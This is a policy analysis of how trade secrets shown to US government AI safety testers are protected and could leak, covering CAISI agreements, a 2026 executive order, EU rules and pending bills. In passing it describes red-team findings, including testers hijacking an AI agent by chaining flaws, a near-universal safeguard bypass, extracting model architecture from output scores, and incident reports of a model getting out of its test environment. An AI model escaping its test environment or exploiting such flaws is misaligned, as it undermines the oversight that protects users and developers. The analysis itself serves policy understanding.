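# How the US government handles trade secrets disclosed in AI safety testing, and how they could leak

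## What can an AI safety test reveal about a company's secrets?

AI safety testing checks AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or designing biological weapons, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. Testers mainly examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, which a handful of companies build. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily under a June 2026 executive order. Non-profit groups and private firms do similar work by agreement with the companies.

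A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns little that a paying customer could not. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access helps testers catch dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss. Deeper access also shows testers more of what the company wants to keep from its competitors. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an outside evaluator unlikely, but many kinds of information could leak.

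### What a frontier company keeps secret

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model, given suitable software and hardware. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that a thief gets the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into them, and can then modify the model or build on it. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

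Training methods are a separate asset. Toner groups them under "algorithmic secrets", which include the model's architecture (its design), the recipe of training steps, practical know-how, and research ideas. A rival could apply any of these to its next model. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) also counts knowledge of what does not work among an AI company's possible secrets. A failed experiment can take as much computing time as a successful one, and a rival that learns of the failure can skip the experiment.

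Training data ranges from trillions of words scraped off the internet to examples people wrote by hand and rankings of competing answers. A rival can scrape most of the same web pages itself, so it would be more interested in the handmade material and in which sources the company kept, how it filtered them, in what proportions it mixed them, and how it generated artificial text to fill the gaps. A good description of that process could be useful even without the data.

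Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and using classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. A competitor could copy these safeguards and save some development work. An attacker would probably gain more, because the classifiers' thresholds, or a list of prompts the classifiers miss, would provide most of the information needed to plan a way around them.

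A safety test can also reveal the company's own risk analyses, which are internal papers on what its models can do, how fast they are improving, how much computing power each line of research uses and what the next model will probably achieve. A rival could use them to decide where to spend its own money. Hattingh points out that even the fact that a developer has reached or is pursuing some capability might be a secret.

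### Which of these are trade secrets in law

The U.S. Code (2021), at title 18, section 1839(3), defines trade secrets as "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, tangible or intangible and however stored, that meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

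Congress changed the definition's wording from "the public" to another person who can obtain economic value from the information, according to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. The new wording makes sense for AI. Hardly any member of the public knows how to train a frontier model, so it is more useful to ask whether competing laboratories already know a technique.

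Weights and unpublished training methods easily meet the value condition, and the word "potential" leaves room for a research idea that nobody has tried yet. A curated dataset may qualify as a whole even if many of its pages are on the open web, because the statute lists compilations, but a plain scrape that any rival could repeat has a weaker claim. Among safeguards, a cheap and accurate classifier has obvious commercial value. A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) that a tester discovers may not fit the definition well, because competitors would hardly profit from it, even though a leak could do great harm. The value of a risk analysis depends on its content. A rival would gain little from a finding that a model cannot help with bioweapons, but could gain a lot from a breakdown of which research methods are working.

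The second condition concerns the company's conduct, and here too the items differ:

- **Weights** sit in files to which a company can restrict access. If it publishes them for anyone to download, it gives up the secret.
- **Methods** circulate in internal documents and chat channels, so the company depends on access limits and on its employees' promises of confidentiality. Toner recounts that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal channels and took information of this kind.
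- **Data** often passes through suppliers. Hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a provider of training data to leading US laboratories, in spring 2026. The terms on which a company shares data with such a firm are part of its protective measures.
- **Safeguards** face the public. What a user can work out by lawful probing is hard to call secret; the internal thresholds and test prompts are another matter.
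- **Risk analyses** often exist in two versions, and the company can claim protection only for what it left out of the published one.

The law requires reasonable precautions, so a theft does not by itself show that a company's precautions were inadequate. According to the Ninth Circuit's commentary, prosecutors also need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed the secret.

Publication normally ends trade secret protection, because the information's value no longer comes from competitors not knowing it, and no court order can make it secret again. But a company can share a secret with people who have a duty to keep it confidential. Employees, suppliers and auditors routinely see trade secrets, and as long as they must neither use the information for themselves nor pass it on, competitors still don't have it. Hattingh counts confidentiality obligations among the measures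 by which a firm treats information as secret. So a company can show its weights or risk forecasts to a government tester and keep its rights, provided the tester has a duty to keep them secret. Without that duty, the company will have trouble showing both that the information's value comes from competitors not knowing it and that it treated the information as secret.

Often nobody settles whether a document is a trade secret until a court has to decide. Until then, Hattingh observes, firms have an incentive to treat anything that could arguably be a trade secret as one. Much of what they show testers may count only as confidential commercial information, a broader category that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act also protects.

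### What each level of access exposes

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into black-box (the tester sees only inputs and outputs), grey-box (the tester sees some of the internals) and white-box (the tester sees all of the internals), and treat information about the model separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of what an auditor might ask for, including board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The table combines the two schemes.

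| Access | What the tester gets | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Answers to prompts, sometimes before release and sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The existence and abilities of an unreleased model; outputs that a rival could train on |
| A model without safeguards | A version without refusal training, or with the filters switched off | The model's full dangerous abilities; how much work the safeguards do; a tool for misuse, if outsiders gain access |
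| Fine-tuning access | The ability to train the model further on the tester's own data | Datasets and techniques that strip out safeguards |
| White-box access | Internal activity, training signals and sometimes the weights | The architecture; enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model; the model itself, if the tester holds the file |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Training records, computing budgets, full test reports, forecasts, explanations from the people who did the work | Methods, dead ends, plans, known weaknesses, the likely abilities of future models |

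Even modest access can reveal details of a model's design. A language model chooses each word by scoring every word in its vocabulary, and testers like to see the scores because they allow better estimates of what the model can do. But the model computes those tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers. Anyone who collects enough sets of scores can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list, which is a basic fact about the architecture. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a way grey-box testers could uncover a company's design. They add that white-box access might in some cases allow a tester to recover parameters of the model, although a company can lower that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers.

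The outputs in the first row matter because of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Toner reports that Anthropic judged more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to be distillation attempts by three Chinese firms. A test team's saved transcripts would probably be a tiny fraction of that, so leaked transcripts would be a poor substitute for querying the public product. Transcripts from an unreleased model, or ones that include the model's reasoning, could still interest a competitor.

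The last row does not really rank above the others, because a tester can read documents and interview staff without having access to the model. What people know is also harder to keep separate than files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### When the analysis is the secret

The clearest example so far is a private assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, studies of how much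 AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report.

METR could publish its headline result, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it, but METR did include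 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

None of this required handing over a model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The sensitive material was measurement and analysis. A written analysis can be as sensitive as the weights, because knowing what is making research faster and what is holding it back might help a rival with every model it builds afterwards, while a copy of the weights gives it only one.

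The redactions show what Anthropic considered dangerous to reveal, and outsiders cannot check that judgement. It is consistent with an earlier statement by the company, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. But a company that chooses its own redactions has reason to remove more than necessary, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

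The episode also complicates an argument in Toner's testimony. She finds that the information governments most need overlaps very little with trade secrets. Her list includes test results, developers' reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient, and data on progress towards automating AI research, which is what METR was studying. Her argument holds fairly well for conclusions, which METR was free to share, but less well for the evidence behind them, which a government tester needs to verify a company's claim.

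### Why a method travels more easily than a file, and may still be hard to use

Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, so copying them takes time and a connection or a storage device, and the company has a chance to notice. But a training method may fit in a few sentences, perhaps one, and somebody can read it in a report, remember it and repeat it months later without any log recording the leak. Toner says researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets to other companies in their heads. Hattingh imagines a safety test so simple in principle that a competitor could rebuild it from the basic premise alone. Leaks of this kind are also harder to prove, because a rival using the same method can claim to have found it independently, which the law allows.

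Someone who steals a secret may still be unable to profit from it. Running stolen weights at commercial scale takes many advanced chips, and US export controls keep some of those chips from some buyers. The stolen model also becomes outdated as its owner trains a better one, and if METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress is right, the thief's advantage fades faster than it used to. Using a stolen method also takes chips, usually for training, along with data and engineers who can adapt it to a different architecture. The sentence describing the method in the report may leave out the small adjustments that made it work. Toner similarly argues that a stolen chip design is of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory.

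How much time a leaked method would save a competitor is therefore mostly guesswork, and it surely depends on who receives the method. A thief with a modest research staff and enough chips to run a model would probably gain more from the model file than from a description of the method. Another frontier laboratory might gain more from one good paragraph in a risk assessment, because it already has a comparable model and the chips and staff to test a new idea within days.

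## What access does the government have today, and what secrecy does it promise?

The US government tests frontier models only with the companies' consent, though it briefly had the power to demand some information about them. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), usually cited as EO 14110, was President Biden's main order on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and their red-team test results. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Until the government wrote its own testing guidelines, the red-team results had to include any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find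 and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Officials got no access to the models under this rule. The company ran its own tests and reported the results, so the secrets at risk were those in its reports, such as training plans and weaknesses in the safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray. The federal testing arrangements now in force are formally voluntary.

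### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The older agreements continue under updated memoranda of understanding, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

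*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), officially outlines the testing. CAISI tests models before and after their release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government can participate, and testing can take place in classified environments.

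Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports what the companies say they hand over. Anthropic had given CAISI released and unreleased models and detailed documentation of known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and testing procedures with the government's scientists, and OpenAI was working with CAISI on a variant of its latest model for defensive cybersecurity. xAI did not reply to the reporters in time.

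The most extensive disclosures on record went to the UK. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards, models with their guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring. The article is less specific about what OpenAI gave CAISI, which may not have received the same access. Anthropic gave both governments access to its classifiers.

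The tests also produce sensitive information that neither side had before. OpenAI's engineers knew of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but thought they were useless to an attacker. Researchers working with NIST combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture after government testers found a way around it that worked on almost any request. Until the company fixes such a flaw, the testers' notes amount to instructions for an attack. Trade secret law may protect these notes poorly, so an agreement that covered only what the company hands over would leave out some of the most dangerous material.

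NIST's announcement contains no confidentiality terms, though the companies are very unlikely to have signed without any. The wording of those terms matters when evaluators from several agencies join a test. A promise by CAISI alone may not be enough, so the company would want every participating agency to be under the same duty of confidentiality.

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the president's new order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If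 those reports include test results, more people will see the results.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order, clause by clause

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second route of access. The order is mostly about cyber defence, but section 3 covers access to models. It gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to design the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three had to consult the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

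Clause (a) orders a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process will also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Skill with biological weapons plays no part in the definition. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are classified. The classification system therefore gives the government's measuring methods more protection than the order gives the companies' secrets.

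Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts. The first lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. To get an answer, the developer would presumably have to reveal at least that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

The second part is access. A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" requirements of six kinds, none of which the order defines. The table lists what a confidentiality agreement would normally specify for each kind.

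| Requirement | What a company would want it to settle |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Which information counts as secret, and for how long |
| Cybersecurity | Where the model runs, who can connect to it, how well the agency defends those systems |
| Insider risk | How the agency screens and monitors the people it lets in |
| Intellectual property | That a test gives the government no ownership or licence |
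| Use | Whether officials may do anything with the model besides evaluate it |
| Nondisclosure | Whether the agency may pass information to other agencies, contractors or Congress |

The limit on use probably matters more here than in an ordinary commercial agreement. The NSA spies on foreign computer networks, and a model is covered because it is good at breaking into them, so the agency has a reason to want it for more than testing. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

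The wording has some gaps. The six requirements apply to access to covered models, and the clause does not mention internal documents or interviews with staff, which may reveal more valuable secrets than the model's answers. It also does not require the government to delete its notes and copies when the 30 days end. The framework could have filled these gaps, but the order did not require it to.

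The 30 days end when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which need not be when it is released to the public. The third part covers these partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This part lists no protections. A hospital or water utility that tries a model through an ordinary interface will learn little about how it works. A large technology or security company with its own AI products might learn more, and Ropes & Gray warn that the choice of partners could have significant competitive effects.

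Under clause (c), nothing in the section may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's client alert, concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and they keep any powers they have under other laws.

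### What a company could enforce after a leak

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies, or its officers, employees and agents. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders. If an official on a test team copied a description of a company's safeguards and a competitor obtained it, the company could not sue on the ground that the order called for appropriate insider-risk controls, even if it could show that the agency had hardly any.

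The clause does not take away rights that come from other sources. A federal employee who discloses business secrets without authorization may still have committed a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, and the company might have a claim for money under other federal law. The company would also probably not lose trade secret protection by showing the secret to officials if a statute or signed agreement required them to keep it confidential.

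A company's protection depends heavily on what it gets the government to sign. If the document is a binding contract, the company can try to sue for breach. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, which may be contracts or may only record what the parties intend to do, depending on their terms. On the day of the order, most of the terms that would determine how safe a secret was still had to be negotiated. WilmerHale told its clients to expect careful negotiation over which materials they would provide, how the government would handle trade secrets and weights, how long the access would last, and who would receive the information.

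### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to spell out the six kinds of protection that the order only names. The White House would not reveal its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process and not the framework, but an official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. Outsiders therefore cannot see or judge the terms on which the government promises to keep secrets.

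OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and reportedly sent back joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). A joint response is not surprising, because these competitors have much the same interest in limiting what officials can copy and pass on. Axios mentions that companies wanted to know early whether a model under development was likely to be covered. The law firms' advice is a reasonable guide to what else a careful company would have requested.

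On August 4 the White House went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies among those present. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings that day, who spoke to Axios anonymously. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives these details:

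- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define either of those conditions. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who gains access to them.
- Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, and no single office would run it.
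- The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

The last point helps the companies because a nearly finished model will be public within weeks, so a leak about its abilities soon loses its value, whereas a leak about an early version would show competitors what the company was working on. The logs would also help investigators identify suspects after a leak, and might deter some people from copying anything. But logs cannot stop people from remembering what they read, and spreading the review over several agencies adds people and computer systems that could leak.

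The reports also leave open where the "high-security environments" are. If they belong to the government and hold the full model, the weights have left the company's control, and a thief has a second place to steal them from. Most of that danger disappears if officials instead log in to a model hosted on the company's own servers.

Axios also wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. That would guard against risky internal use of unreleased models, but it would not protect any secrets. It seems at least as likely that the limit applies to government employees, because the sentence appears next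 to ones about secure storage and access logs, which sound like rules for people handling someone else's property. Nobody outside the briefings can settle this without the text, and the answer greatly affects how much protection the framework offers.

### Developments from September to December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) surveyed what the public did not know about it. By then, several agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect arrangements like OpenAI's with the British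 institute. It would leave fewer governments able to leak a company's secrets, but also fewer skilled testers looking for flaws.

The White House has also set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days for its work and has told AI companies to report incidents. Incident reports are another way for secrets to reach the government, because a useful account of how a model got out of its test environment has to explain how the company built that environment and which safeguard failed.

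On December 3, the task force's chairs and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals in their accord, which a Semafor report describes as nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, the earliest deadline. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that they set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

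An auditor hired by the company is in some ways a safer recipient of secrets than a federal agency, because the company can write the confidentiality terms and sue the auditor for breaking them. But if the auditor passed any findings on to the task force, the government would have them, and the company would then need protection from the government as well.

### How voluntary is it?

Several writers think that a company can no longer refuse. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and publicly said it was doing so at the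 government's request. On July 8, the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank argues that the government now approves releases one at a time, and that each developer has noticed what happened to Anthropic.

Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used similar language to Nolan. The White House also applied milder pressure. In June it publicly urged Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

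Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues on the other side that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, that the order does not invoke one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The argument is probably right about a general permit system, but it would not have helped Anthropic much, because the Commerce Department used export controls against two particular models and did not need the order.

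The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, given how good the model was at hacking. The action also doesn't look like a penalty for refusing tests, because Anthropic had been giving CAISI unreleased models since at least the previous September. The events of June and July are strong evidence that the government can delay a release, but weaker evidence that it can make a company hand over its weights or internal documents.

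Still, a company with a model ready to launch loses money every week it waits. If it believes officials could delay the launch, it will struggle to insist on keeping the weights on its own servers or on a clause that makes the government pay for leaks. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with many participants to become nearly obligatory, in which case later entrants may have to accept whatever secrecy terms the first few companies negotiated. Smaller developers that have never seen the framework are least able to object.

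### Compulsory access in the European Union

The EU AI Act makes access compulsory and imposes a duty of confidentiality. It applies to providers that put general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the EU market. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to check whether they comply.

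If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a Union-wide risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model directly. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article does not mention weights, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover them. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026.

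Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including the outside experts, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The duty has exceptions taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, including one that protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

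A European provider must give the Commission access when required, but it can read the secrecy rules before it hands anything over and can legally hold officials to them. An American developer can refuse access, though that may displease the government. If it agrees, it has to rely on terms that it may see only after an invitation to the White House. In the United States, a power like the Commission's to compel access exists only in bills before Congress.

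## What would the bills before Congress compel companies to hand over?

The bills before Congress differ mainly in who would receive the secrets. A Senate bill would let the Energy Department collect code, training data and model weights for its own tests. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would send private assessors into the companies, and the assessors would report to the Commerce Department. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so these bills matter mostly as drafts for the next Congress.

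### The Energy Department bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would give the government the deepest access. It would apply to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in President Biden's order, regardless of the company's size. These developers would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. The bill's examples are the underlying code, the training data, the weights, the software that implements the system, and details of its training and architecture.

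The Secretary could ask for more, because the bill introduces the list with "may include". The only limit is that the material must be "necessary to carry out the program". The program would test for jailbreaks, develop containment plans, help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control, and propose options for oversight, up to nationalization. Almost any internal document would help with one of these aims.

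A company that withheld material could not give anyone outside the company access to its system, and it would owe at least $1 million a day. For a company with billions in revenue, the minimum fine, about $365 million a year, would probably hurt less than the ban on release.

The bill provides little protection in return. Testing would be classified, as would assessments by outside parties where feasible. This has some value because classified work is normally done by vetted staff on isolated computers. But a company's training recipe does not become classified just because testers used it in a secure room. Officials would have to decide that its release could damage national security. They might well decide that about the weights of a model that is good at hacking, but less readily about a clever way of filtering web pages.

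Beyond that, the bill has no confidentiality clause, no exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), no penalty for leaking, and no duty to delete anything after a test. General laws would have to fill the gap:

- **The Trade Secrets Act** applies mainly to federal employees, but contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories.
- **FOIA's Exemption 4** would let the department refuse public requests for such material.
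- **The laws on classified information** apply to contractors as well as officials, but only to material that somebody has actually classified.
- **The federal law against trade secret theft** also applies to everyone. It requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so it would not cover a careless leak.

Federal cybersecurity law would also require the department to secure its systems. None of these rules limits how many people may see a company's weights or how long the department may keep them. The department could set those limits in agreements with each company, but a company that faces a ban on release has little power to bargain.

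Trade secrets could also leak through reports to Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan that analyzes the test results. The bill does not require the Secretary to leave trade secrets out of the plan.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

The House proposal started as a much larger text, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on June 4, two days after the president signed his order on voluntary testing (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have forced the strongest laboratories to "open up their models" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive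 Discussion Draft*, 2026).

The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks and reworked the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. On July 23, they introduced the resulting bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is the version described below.

The bill requires more of larger companies. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need an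 independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

Both kinds of assessor would get timely, unredacted access to records, staff, systems and anything else they reasonably need. A company that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. The bill does not require anyone to deliver weights to the government, but an IVO could probably insist on examining them on the company's own machines.

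### What the company can insist on

Section 4(c)(1) lets the company impose security protocols on its annual auditor. The company can limit note-taking, forbid copying, keep all materials on its premises and require confidentiality. A careful company would want similar rules for government testers.

The company would have less control over an IVO. Section 5(e)(2) permits only "reasonable" protocols, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in a report that the government reads. The IVO must also keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years, so the company cannot stop it from keeping records. The bill does not specify where the IVO must keep them, so a company might try to insist on a locked archive in its own building, and an IVO might object that its client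 would then control its evidence.

If an IVO hires specialist subcontractors for part of the work, Section 5(d)(2) puts them under the same obligations as the IVO, including confidentiality. This is useful because the specialist who examines the most technical material may otherwise have no agreement with the company. A company could presumably sue an assessor that broke its agreement. Section 5(q) gives licensed IVOs immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, but that immunity should not cover an ordinary leak to a competitor.

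To get a license, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has sound methods and qualified staff. The bill's licensing criteria do not require it to show that it can protect its own computers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules for submitting reports securely and protecting trade secrets, and could probably add that requirement there.

### What reaches officials

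A company may black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but section 4(f)(2)(C) requires it to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy. Unredacted copies from every frontier developer would therefore accumulate in one government office. The bill is inconsistent about the annual audit, because section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted report. A company would be wise to assume that Commerce will get the full report.

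Companies would also send the Under Secretary reports on critical incidents and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Section 4(g)(3) limits access to these reports to staff with a "specific need to know". This limit does not apply to the IVOs' reports or to the unredacted copies of published documents.

The FOIA exemption has a different gap. Section 5(r) covers only assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under section 5, which is the section on IVOs. The protections therefore fit together badly:

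| Material at the Commerce Department | Need-to-know limit | FOIA exemption in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Yes | No |
| IVO reports and supporting materials | No | Yes |
| Unredacted copies of documents published under section 4 | No | No |

Commerce would have to rely on FOIA Exemption 4 where the bill has no exemption of its own. The gap looks like an oversight, since there is no obvious reason to protect an IVO's report better than a company's own account of how its weights were stolen.

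State attorneys general could also opt in to receive copies. Under section 4(i), they would get the incident reports and risk summaries. The need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary, so it would not control who reads them in a state office. Section 5(k) lets them receive the IVOs' reports too. It is unclear whether these would be the full versions, because section 5(j) sends the states a redacted copy and section 5(n) gives only federal officials the right to request the unredacted one. The bill allows but does not require the Under Secretary to write rules for secure transmission to the states. Its FOIA exemption would not override a state's own public records law.

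The government can overrule a company that hides too much of an IVO report from the public. Under section 5(j)(2), the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review the redaction, reading the full report in private if necessary, and decides whether the bill permits it. The Under Secretary could therefore rule on their own challenge. The section does not give the company a hearing, but the company could probably ask a court to intervene before the passage became public.

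None of the bill's penalties applies to an official who leaks. The heaviest are in section 8, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violates a suspension order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates one could spend ten years in prison. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply to a federal official who leaks, but it does not generally cover employees of a state attorney general or an IVO.

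### Following one secret through the FRONTIER Act

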